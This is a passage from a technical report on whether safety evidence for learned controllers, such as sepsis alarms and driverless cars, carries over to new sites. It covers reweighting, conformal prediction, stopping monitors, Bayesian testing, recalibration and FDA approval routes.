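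Some researchers deliberately test on unusual sites. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* ranks the 206 eICU hospitals by how far their average length of stay departs from the overall average. It tests on the 20 most extreme and trains on the next ten. The average stay was 155 hours in the test hospitals and 120 in the training hospitals. Such a test can show how badly a model does at an unusual site, at least when the site differs in a way that someone thought to rank, but it can't give a probability for the next site.

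Performance at a hospital in a new country is harder to predict. Nine hospitals in one country are a sample of only one country, so they provide no information about how much countries differ, and the assessor has to assume a value. Suppose average AUROCs vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as between hospitals. Even if both standard deviations are known exactly, the prediction interval for a hospital in a second country runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. If countries differ twice as much, the interval runs from about 0.45 to 1, and the record from the first nine hospitals is almost no help in predicting the AUROC at the tenth.

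## What can be learned from the target site before failures are counted there?

Results from earlier sites are little help when the next site is unlike all of them. But a hospital has records of its own patients before it switches on an alarm, and a company can film a city's streets before its cars drive themselves there. This data shows what situations occur at the new site, but not whether the controller would fail in them. An assessor can combine it with the controller's record at earlier sites to estimate the failure rate at the new one, or use it to decide when the controller should stop.

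### Reweighting the source record

Importance weighting is the correction for covariate shift mentioned earlier, which gives the source record the target's mix of conditions. The weight of a scenario in condition c is its share at the target divided by its share at the source:

w(c) = q(c) / p(c)

In the rain example, clear scenarios get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and rainy ones get 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted failure rate is then

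0.9 · 0.67 · 0.0001 + 0.1 · 4 · 0.001 = 0.00046

which is the true rate in the target city with the same risk in rain.

The estimate is less precise than an ordinary average, because it depends heavily on a few rainy scenarios. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted scenarios that would give the same precision:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 10,000 source scenarios, the effective sample size is 5,000. In general, it is the number of scenarios divided by one plus the chi-square divergence, which is 1.0 here. If only 1% of the source scenarios were rainy, each rainy scenario would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to 611, about one sixteenth of the original number.

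Even these figures are too optimistic for rare failures that happen mostly in rain. If 1% of the source scenarios are rainy, the record has 100 of them, and there is a 90% chance that none ends in failure. The estimate would then be about 0.00006, far too low. A single rainy failure would add 0.004, four times the limit of 0.001. The method is right on average over many records, but an assessor has only one, so the estimate could be far too low or far too high.

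At real sites, the weights also have to be estimated. A common method is to pool scenarios from both sites, train a classifier to guess which site each came from, and use the odds it gives for the target site as the weight. If the pool has equally many scenarios from each site, a rainy one is four times as likely to come from the target, so its weight is 4. Recording more conditions quickly reduces the effective sample size. If ten independent conditions each rise from 10% to 40%, a weighted estimate from 10,000 scenarios is only about as precise as an unweighted estimate from ten.

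Privacy rules may prevent a target hospital from sharing patient records. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) therefore reweights the source data until its weighted averages match the target's summary statistics, such as average age. Populations with matching averages can still differ greatly, since a hospital where everyone is 60 has the same average age as one where half the patients are 30 and half are 90. The paper also develops a more flexible method for cases where this balancing isn't valid.

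### Overlap and concept shift

Importance weighting works only under two conditions. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call them positivity and conditional transportability. Positivity, or overlap, means that every kind of case at the target also occurs at the source. An assessor can check this in principle, though it is hard with many features. Conditional transportability means there is no concept shift, and nobody can test it without outcomes from the target. If it fails, as in the city with poor drainage, importance weighting gives the wrong rate.

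Steingrimsson and colleagues propose calculating how the answer changes as this second condition fails. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor in every situation:

odds at target = e^η · odds at source

When η is zero, there is no concept shift. For rare failures, multiplying the odds multiplies the failure rate by almost the same factor, so the estimate of 0.00046 reaches the limit of 0.001 at a factor of about 2.2. The assessor can ask whether the target's roads could plausibly be 2.2 times as dangerous in the same recorded conditions. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range of η based on how common the outcome could plausibly be at the target. A hospital may have a rough idea of how common an outcome is before it has outcomes for individual patients.

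### What to carry over and what to measure locally

Transportability theory, developed by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, uses causal diagrams to work out which parts of a record apply at another site. Arrows run from causes to effects, such as from rain to standing water and from standing water to crashes. The assessor marks every variable whose own mechanism may differ between the sites. A failure rate under recorded conditions carries over if, once those conditions are known, the marked differences can have no other effect on failure.

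| What differs between the sites | What carries over | What to measure at the target |
|---|---|---|
| How often it rains | Failure rates in clear weather and in rain | Share of rain |
| How often rain leaves standing water | Failure rates in clear weather, and in rain with and without standing water | Share of rain, and how often rain leaves standing water |
| How many patients have sepsis | Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence of sepsis |
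| How other drivers react, if nobody records it | No failure rate that their reactions affect | The failure rate itself |

Suppose the failure rate in rain is 0.0055 with standing water and 0.0005 without it. If 10% of rainy scenarios at the source have standing water, the failure rate in rain there is 0.001. The assessor surveys the target and finds standing water in 90% of rainy scenarios. The predicted rate in rain is then 0.9 · 0.0055 + 0.1 · 0.0005 = 0.005, which is correct for the city with poor drainage, and the assessor has found this higher risk without waiting for a crash. However, only 100 of the 10,000 source scenarios have standing water, and there is a 58% chance that none of them ends in failure.

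The third row of the table assumes a pure prevalence shift. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that sensitivity, false-positive rates and the AUROC are averages over a population, so they can change with the patient mix even without concept shift. In the Boston test, for example, Epic's sepsis model had a much lower specificity among older patients. A hospital with older patients could reuse, at most, the specificity within each age group.

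The diagram is an assumption about which mechanisms differ between the two sites. If the assessor forgets to mark one, the calculation gives a precise estimate for a site unlike the real target, and unlabelled data may not reveal the mistake.

### Estimating a predictor's performance without outcomes

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows that, under conditions like these, one can estimate many common performance measures from source outcomes and a description of the target's patients, even if the prediction model is incorrect.

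Hospitals have a further problem, because some outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. Leaving out the correction for missing tests, their estimate has the form

target error = average of m(x) over target patients + average of w(x) · (error − m(x)) over source patients

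Here m(x) is a second model's estimate of the prediction error for a patient with features x. The first term applies this estimate to the target's patients, and the second corrects it using known source outcomes. If either m or the weights w are exactly right, the overall estimate is right on average. When some source patients were not tested, those who were tested also get more weight if similar patients are rarely tested.

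Ulichney and Coston tried this on American intensive-care data, with one source hospital and three targets that differed in patients' age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so they would know the true error. Their estimate had the least bias at all three targets, while methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be misleading. In a separate simulation with concept shift, every method became more biased as the shift grew. They also used real laboratory results, but couldn't check those estimates because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown.

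Another approach uses the network's confidence. If a network is on average 90% confident in its answers on 1,000 unlabelled images, the simplest estimate is that 900 answers are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers first adjust the confidence to match the network's accuracy on labelled source data. One method divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence.

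Using one T for every class works badly when one class is rare. In a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, an alarm that never goes off misses every case but is still 98% accurate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust T separately for each class, which also lets them estimate sensitivity and the share of alarms that are true. They combine several confidence scores and test the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks. The method reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods, by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining structures in images.

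Li and colleagues mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner protocol. The method can fail when prevalence shifts. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different sepsis rates, an estimate that treated the predicted risks as accurate at the second hospital would give about three times too many true cases among patients with a predicted risk of 20%.

Agreement between models is another indirect measure. If two models give different yes-or-no answers on 10% of cases, exactly one is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must add up to at least 10%. But agreement doesn't set an upper limit on their errors, because two models trained on the same data may miss the same pedestrians. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that indirect measures fail when a shift changes the errors but not the measure,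 or the measure but not the errors. The city with poor drainage is an example if its rainy scenes look the same to both models.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit that a new error will rarely exceed. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path, and its developers record the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each of N past runs. For an allowed miss rate of α, the limit is the k-th smallest of these distances, where

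k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 1,000 past runs and an α of 0.1, the limit is the 901st smallest distance. If the new run is exchangeable with the past ones, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so it exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time. The car then plans a path that keeps it away from the predicted position by at least the limit plus a fixed safety distance. An α of 0.001 requires at least 999 past runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs.

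Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted form of conformal prediction for covariate shift in 2019. Each past run gets its importance weight, and the limit is the distance below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. The total includes the new run's own weight, which counts as lying above every recorded distance. At an α of 0.001, a rainy scenario with a weight of 4 therefore needs about 4,000 past runs for the limit to be finite. If only 1% of source runs were rainy, its weight would be higher and it would need about 40,000.

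A robust form, published by Cauchois and colleagues in 2024, doesn't need the weights. It covers every target site within a chosen divergence of the source, but it requires a stricter limit. If the chi-square divergence may be as large as 1.0, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% at the target requires a limit that misses only about 0.8% of the time at the source. Guaranteeing 0.1% at the target requires a miss rate of about one in a million at the source, and setting a limit that strict takes about a million past runs.

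### When a new policy changes how people behave

A record of how pedestrians move around a slow car may not apply to a faster one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the 2025 work on a vehicle whose path affects the people around it, adapts conformal prediction to this problem. The developers start with a very cautious limit r and record how the others behave. They calculate the conformal limit q from those runs, and then add an allowance for the reaction to the next policy:

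new limit = q + β · (change in policy)

β is the most that other people's paths can change per unit of change in the controller's actions. The new policy depends on the new limit, so each has to be known before the other. To solve this, the paper also assumes a cap on how much the policy changes when the limit changes. The product of β and this cap is κ. If κ is below 1 and q is below the old limit r, the new limit is

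(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with six drones, one drone's limit started at 8 metres, with κ set to 0.6. The first runs gave a q of about 1.31 metres. The method moved the limit only part of the way to q, to (1.31 + 0.6 · 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and then collected new runs. The limit reached about 1 metre after five updates.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian was supposed to stay within the limit in 90% of runs. Without the allowance, this share fell almost to zero in the early rounds, while the full method kept it at the target. In the drone test, even the simpler methods avoided every collision, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions.

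The guarantee depends on β, which the developers must assume or estimate from data, and they must start with a limit that is already safe. Whoever makes a safety claim usually chooses the size of the shift it allows for, whether as a β, a divergence or an η, and a developer who wants approval has an incentive to choose a small value. Unlabelled data from the target can show that a chosen divergence between inputs is too small, but it can't show how much the risk within each situation has changed. It is more informative to report the largest shift at which the claim still holds, such as the factor of 2.2 in the rain example, and let someone else judge whether the target could exceed it.

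### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

A monitor can instead watch the controller in operation and make it stop when its inputs look unfamiliar. In a closed loop, the monitor has to look ahead, because a drone flying towards a tree may still be in a familiar state when it is too late to turn. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes an early method called a Lyapunov density model. It gives every state s and action a the score

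G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) }

P is how common the state and action are in the training data, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The score is therefore the greatest unfamiliarity the controller will face, even if it chooses its later actions to keep unfamiliarity as low as possible. The controller may take only actions with a score below a cutoff.

The user chooses the cutoff. Kang's simulated hopping robot fell over when the cutoff was too loose and stood still when it was too strict. Kang also warns that a learned monitor can make mistakes in unfamiliar states, which are the states it is needed for. At a site with different dynamics, the monitor's forecast of the next state may also be wrong.

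An unfamiliar input is not necessarily a dangerous one. Badea and colleagues demonstrated this with two public networks that read chest X-rays. Each network summarises an image as 1,024 numbers h, and its last layer multiplies them by a matrix W to score five diseases. Many changes δ to those numbers have no effect on the scores:

W(h + δ) = Wh whenever Wδ = 0

They made six such changes. A monitor that tracked a compressed form of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm for all six, although no diagnosis had changed. A monitor that tracked the five scores raised no alarms.

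The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing their brightness. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the second in 52%. The first monitor's signals were no better than a simple average from other tests at predicting the loss of accuracy in the networks' probabilities, while some signals based on the outputs were better. But one of the first monitor's signals ranked best at predicting loss of AUROC, so the choice of monitor depends on which loss matters. The image changes were artificial, and neither network met the researchers' minimum for accuracy before the test began.

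Familiar inputs can also be dangerous, because a monitor can't detect a difference that its inputs don't contain. For example, rain in the city with poor drainage may look ordinary on camera, and two patients with the same glucose reading may need different doses of insulin.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, make a controller stop only when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that affects what it should do. Their method needs recordings of an expert's situations and actions at the source site, but only the situations from the target site, such as dashcam video without the steering commands. Many possible controllers fit the source recordings equally well. One of them drives while a small group of others serves as validators, and the system stops as soon as any validator would act differently. For example, controllers that all learned from dry roads might agree on a dry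 street in a new city but disagree about when to brake on ice.

A symmetry argument shows why a small group of validators can be enough. If K validators and one further controller come from the same random draw, the chance that this controller disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. Goel and colleagues use this to choose a group that works whichever fitting controller matches the expert. They prove that the system rarely stops at the source and that, before it stops at the target, it does almost as well as the expert. For controllers whose actions involve no chance, the error in both guarantees shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so reducing it to 0.001 takes about a million recordings or more.

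A system that does almost as well as the expert can still be unsafe, since the expert may also crash on flooded roads. The guarantee also limits how often the system stops at the target only if the difference in dynamics is bounded. Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander that was trained without wind and then flown in wind. With a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over to the expert in calm air but often did so in wind. They chose the validators by a simpler method than the one in their proof.

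### The cost of stopping

Stopping is safe only if what happens next is safe. If a controller hands over in a share a of scenarios, the overall failure rate is

R = (1 − a) · (failure rate when it continues) + a · (failure rate after it hands over)

Suppose the controller in the rain example hands over to a person whenever it rains, and sudden handovers in rain fail at a rate of 0.002. The overall failure rate at the target is then 0.6 · 0.0001 + 0.4 · 0.002 = 0.00086. If the controller had continued in the rain, the rate would have been 0.00206 in the city with poor drainage and 0.00046 in the city with ordinary roads. Handing over therefore cuts the failure rate by more than half in the first city and almost doubles it in the second. A report that counted only the scenarios the controller completed would give 0.0001 in both cities.

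Goel and colleagues account for part of this drawback with a second guarantee, which compares the whole run, including the time after the handover, with a run by the expert alone. This penalises a controller that hands over a car that is already about to crash. But the guarantee assumes that the expert takes over immediately and acts as well as usual, and neither is certain. Waymo's remote assistant, for example, made a mistake about the school bus.

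Hospitals also have to decide how to count patients whom a model can't score in time. Epic's sepsis model, for example, can't score a patient until a blood count is available. The number of handovers can also change with the site. A car that asks for help whenever it rains does so in 10% of scenarios at the source and 40% at the target, so a remote team sized for the source would get four times as many requests as it was sized for.

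## How much local testing is still needed?

An assessor who reuses nothing from earlier sites needs about 3,000 failure-free scenarios at the target to support a failure rate below 0.001. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent scenarios all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for a rate of 0.001 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show that its failure rate is below one per 1,000 trips, a controller has to complete 3,000 test trips at the new site without a failure. A controller with a higher failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. For other small limits, the number of trips needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. The trips have to be a random sample of the conditions at the new site, so 3,000 summer trips are no evidence of how the controller performs in snow.

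Good controllers often fail this test too. A controller with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 scenarios without a failure. If the assessor plans to allow one failure, the test requires about 4,700 scenarios.

The same formula gives the number of miles a driverless fleet must drive without a serious crash to show that it does no worse than human drivers. The benchmarks and mileage come from Waymo's figures to June 2026, and the benchmarks count crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

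| City | Human serious crashes per million miles | Crash-free miles needed (millions) | Miles driven (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 7.7 | 82.4 |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Austin | 0.17 | 17.6 | 21.1 |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 20.0 | 67.1 |
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 30.0 | 92.1 |

Phoenix needs about four times as many miles as San Francisco because its human drivers have fewer serious crashes. Waymo's rates imply one serious crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Accounting for these crashes raises the requirements to about 47 million miles in Phoenix and 16 million in San Francisco. Both cities still have enough miles, and only Atlanta falls short.

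Deaths are rarer, so testing for them takes far more miles. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week across all its cities, so its fleet would take about 16 months to cover that distance.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a controller before local testing starts, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They state a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could fully justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only a few constraints on the prior, then calculate the lowest confidence in the safety claim across all priors that satisfy those constraints.

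Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, from design checks and simulation, that the failure rate is at most 0.0001. The claim to support is a rate below 0.001. If no failures occur, the worst prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 0.0001 and 20% just above 0.001, because those two rates are the hardest to tell apart. After n scenarios without a failure, the confidence is

0.8 · 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 · 0.999ⁿ)

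This reaches 95% after 1,731 scenarios, compared with 2,995 without the prior belief. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, it takes 5,710. (The two kinds of 95% differ. The first test limits how often a bad controller passes, while this one gives a probability that the controller in question is good.)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim that it is at least as safe as those drivers. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. If there is a single death, it would take 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with about 1.2 billion under an ordinary prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

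The method grew out of assessments of conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao adapted it in 2020 to a system that replaces an older one and is thought to be better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao generalised the argument in 2021. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) dropped the assumption that tests are independent. This change matters for driving because one failure can make the next more likely.

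### When the new site is probably no worse

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death and now moves to City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no testing there. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs 19 million miles of testing in City B, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. This is more than it needed in City A, because in this set-up the 90% prior confidence in the car's design applies only to City A.

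Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend this in their 2026 paper on reusing operational evidence, in which a car moves from one season to another. Their example has three constraints:

1. The assessor is 80% confident that the source failure rate is at most 0.0001.
2. The assessor is equally confident of this at the target.
3. The assessor is 90% confident that the target rate is no higher than the source rate.

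The claim is that the failure rate at the target site is below 0.001. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the reported confidence in this claim is 0.844 with no source record and 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free source scenarios. According to the paper, those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 local ones, and the gain from source evidence levels off at a value set by the constraints.

The paper omits its proof and refers to earlier papers for similar proofs. The paper's confidence figures appear too high, because the following prior satisfies all three constraints and gives lower confidence.

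| Prior probability | Source failure rate | Target failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 10% | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 |

With 200 target scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 without source evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 source scenarios. The last row looks odd because it describes a controller that always fails at the source and almost never at the target, but a source rate of 0.005 in that row would have nearly the same effect. Either the calculation uses a constraint that the paper doesn't state, or it contains an error.

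The estimate of 120 local scenarios is more robust than the confidence figures. Under the stated constraints, 1,000 source scenarios are worth about 160 local ones, so the source record is useful but no substitute for local testing. (A rise from 0.844 to 0.899 would be worth about 550 by the single-site formula, so the paper's own figures don't fit together.)

Beyond a certain point, more source evidence lowers confidence. Under the stated constraints, confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 source scenarios and then falls to 0.755 after 10,000. A very long clean record fits a source rate of zero better than a rate of 0.0001. It therefore shifts belief towards the second row of the table, where the source is perfect and the target is not. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect with their two cities and call it "too good to be true".

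The result is also sensitive to how strongly the assessor holds the belief that the target is no worse than the source. If the assessor is 80% confident of this instead of 90%, adding 1,000 clean source scenarios lowers the final confidence from 0.827 to 0.765. The method doesn't protect the assessor if this belief is wrong. In the invented city with poor drainage, the true failure rate is 0.00206, yet there is a 66% chance that 200 local scenarios all pass. The assessor would then report about 85% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit, when it is twice the limit. With 2,995 local scenarios, the chance that all pass is 0.2%.

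### Testing an update with the old controller's data

Once a safe controller is running at a site, its data can be used to test a replacement before the replacement acts there. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, do this with a method called Dejavu. Developers train the new controller in a simulator, and the old one keeps operating at the target. Dejavu then reweights the old controller's runs to estimate what the new one would have cost:

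X = Σ γᵗ · min(ρₜ, ρ_max) · cₜ

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. The weight ρₜ is the one described earlier for the sepsis treatment policy, calculated up to step t, with the new controller replacing the policy and the old controller replacing the doctors. The cap ρ_max, set at 2.72 in the experiments, stops a few runs from dominating the estimate.

Dejavu avoids two of the problems that made this weighting unreliable for doctors' decisions. The old controller is software, so developers know its probabilities exactly, and it acts only on information they can record. But the old controller has to choose its actions partly at random, because a controller that always brakes in a given situation provides no data about what happens if a car doesn't brake there.

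Dejavu's limit on the average cost is always valid, which means that developers can check it after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the new controller passes. The idea comes from betting. To test whether the average cost is as high as m, start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each run by

1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is the cost of the run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. Low costs increase the capital. If the true average is m or higher, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, developers can reject m at 95% confidence, however often they looked.

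The zero-failure test is a special case. Let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let m be 0.001. With the largest allowed bet, the capital reaches 20 after 2,995 scenarios without a failure, but a single failure reduces it to zero. With half that bet, reaching 20 takes 5,987 scenarios without a failure, but a failure only halves the capital, and making up that loss takes another 1,385 scenarios.

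Repeated updates also add risk, because each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe controller. Dejavu therefore limits the total risk over the system's lifetime, to 7.5% in the experiments, and divides it among the tests in shares of one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on, which never add up to more than the total. When a controller passes, its test's share can be reused for later tests, because either the controller was safe and the test made no error, or it was unsafe and the lifetime guarantee has already failed. A separate 2.5% covers the chance that the first controller was unsafe.

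The guarantee assumes that costs have a known maximum, the first controller is safe, and developers do not train a new controller on the data they use to test it. It also assumes that runs are independent, the target's dynamics do not change, and the weights never exceed the cap. Cutting weights off at the cap makes the new controller look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess check for this using the average weight after capping, which should be 1.

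| Simulated task | Cost limit | Average weight left | Target steps used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without exceeding a speed limit | 5 | 0.80 | 9.57 million |
| Reaching a goal while avoiding hazards | 8 | 0.92 | 8.65 million |
| Crossing a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 million |

The average is below 1 in all three tasks, so the assumption failed in each. In the running task, if 20% of the weight were missing at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by up to 20, four times the limit. The true error is probably much smaller, and Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu stayed within the guaranteed safety level in all three tasks. But that result is experimental, and the theorem doesn't fully cover it. The "target" was also a simulation, which differed from the "simulator" in ways such as stronger motors or a slipperier lake.

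Dejavu earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe, including SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators. SPiDR used no target data in the main comparison, but the researchers had first tuned its penalty on the target, and the table omits those trials.

The amount of data needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. To certify a failure rate below 0.001 per run with the same settings, the first test would need about 21,600 runs of the old controller, even if none of them failed. That is about seven times as many runs as a direct test of the new controller would need, but nobody is exposed to the new controller until it passes. Dejavu also needs a safe controller at the target site from the start, so it can help with updates but not with a system's first deployment there.

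### Validation and silent trials in hospitals

For a clinical model, the required sample depends mostly on the number of patients who have the condition. Suppose a hospital wants to measure an alarm's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points and expects it to be about 80%. The number of sepsis cases needed is

0.8 · 0.2 · (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246

If 7% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 3,500 patients, and if 2% do, about 12,300. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would take about two months to reach the smaller number and seven to reach the larger. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 sepsis cases. With 100 cases, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 72% to 88%, and the ratio of observed to predicted cases is uncertain by about 20%. If the hospital also wants to know how the alarm performs for patients over 69, it needs enough cases in that group alone.

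Old records are the cheapest source of these cases, but they can make a model look better than it will perform in use. For instance, if a laboratory result is stamped with the time a nurse drew the blood, the test may give the model that result an hour before it would have arrived in use. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output, so its alarms can't change the outcomes used to judge them. The trial tests the data feed, the timing of scores and the number of alarms per shift. The Boston test of Epic's sepsis model was a silent trial.

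A silent trial can't show whether staff would respond to the alarms or whether patients would benefit. A hospital can find that out only by switching the alarms on, preferably on a few randomly chosen wards first, so that it can compare those wards with the rest.

### Local recalibration

If the model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can correct them with two numbers, a and b:

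log-odds of corrected risk = a + b · (log-odds of predicted risk)

The first number, a, shifts all the risks up or down. If a model moves from a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis to one where 2% do, and nothing else changes, a is −1.3 and b is 1. This lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 6%, as calculated earlier. The second number, b, corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a at 0 and b at 0.7, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 82%, and 10% becomes 18%.

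Estimating the correction's two numbers takes far less data than retraining the model. But the correction keeps patients in the same order (as long as b is positive), so it can't improve the AUROC or fix a model that ranks patients poorly at the new hospital.

The hospital may also need its own alert threshold, as the four health systems that tested Epic's second version did. If it picks the score that catches 60% of 100 local cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the hospital should check the threshold on later patients. Retraining produces a new model, and the old safety record may no longer apply to it. Regulators differ on which of these changes a hospital or manufacturer may make without a new approval.

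### Detecting harm after launch

Safety can get worse after a successful local test, so someone has to keep counting failures. If an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is repeated every month, a system that is working properly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A sequential test avoids this by betting in the opposite direction from Dejavu's. Suppose the limit is 0.001 failures per scenario and the assessor wants to detect a rate of 0.00206. The capital is multiplied by 2.06 after each failure and by 0.99894 after each success. If the true rate is within the limit, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.00206, reaching 20 takes about 7,000 scenarios on average, including about 14 failures. If the true rate is 0.005 and the assessor tunes the bet to that rate, it takes about 740 scenarios on average, including about four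 failures.

This test is slow to detect a late rise in the failure rate, because the capital shrinks while the system is working well. If the failure rate was 0.00046 for the first 10,000 scenarios and then rose to 0.00206, the test would need about 24,000 more scenarios to detect the rise. CUSUM, a common remedy, resets the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It detects late changes much sooner, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

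Many medical outcomes are known only after a delay. If an alarm flags 50 patients a day and the outcome is death within 30 days, the hospital will have flagged 1,500 patients before the first patient's 30 days are up. Deaths are also recorded sooner than survival, which makes the early death rate look too high. Counting each patient only after the full 30 days removes this bias but delays any warning.

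Missing outcomes can hide more harm than the test is designed to detect. Suppose 5% of patients moved to other hospitals and have no recorded outcome, and 1% of the rest died. The true death rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. The hospital can narrow this range only by tracing the missing patients or justifying an assumption about them.

Successful treatment causes a more serious problem. In the invented example from the first section, treatment cut the risk among flagged patients from 40% to 20%. If the hospital recalibrated the model to predict 20% for these patients and called a doctor only when the predicted risk was above 30%, the alarm would stop sounding for the patients it was helping.

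Driverless cars have a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the outcome alone can't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

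The record also has to distinguish unnecessary braking from a failure to brake. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log counts both errors together, even someone trying to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

A hospital can measure the effect of its alarm directly by withholding a small, random share of alerts and comparing outcomes. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once staff believe the alarm saves lives, so the best time to do it is during the rollout, when some wards don't have the alarm yet. Later, the hospital can still track the death rate among all patients with sepsis, whether or not the alarm flagged them. That rate doesn't fall just because the model flags more healthy people, but it also changes with staffing, the season and the mix of patients, so a small harm from the alarm could go unnoticed for years.

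## How do medical regulators carry an approval to new hospitals and countries?

A hospital usually needs no regulator's permission to start using an alarm that another hospital in the same country already uses. Regulators normally approve a device for an intended use, not for a particular hospital. The intended use covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. If the FDA, the American regulator, clears a sepsis alarm for adults in emergency departments, the manufacturer can sell it to any emergency department in the US.

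An intended use, like a car's operational design domain, doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. A hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis and one where 7% do can both satisfy it. How well the approval protects patients at the second hospital therefore depends on how varied the supporting evidence was and on what the hospital checks for itself.

### What the FDA compares

Most AI devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must have data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate doesn't have to use AI, according to FDA's draft guidance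 for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

Substantial equivalence means that a new device is no worse than its predicate, but it doesn't show that either device will work as well at a new hospital. Suppose the predicate catches 80% of cases at the test hospitals and the new device catches 82% of the same cases. The comparison is fair, but both could catch only 60% at a hospital with a different scanner. De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, don't rely on a predicate. Both require the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

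In the draft guidance, the FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It says one test site is generally not enough and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites or health systems may be appropriate. Ideally, these would be in different settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. The FDA also recommends breaking down the results by site and by equipment.

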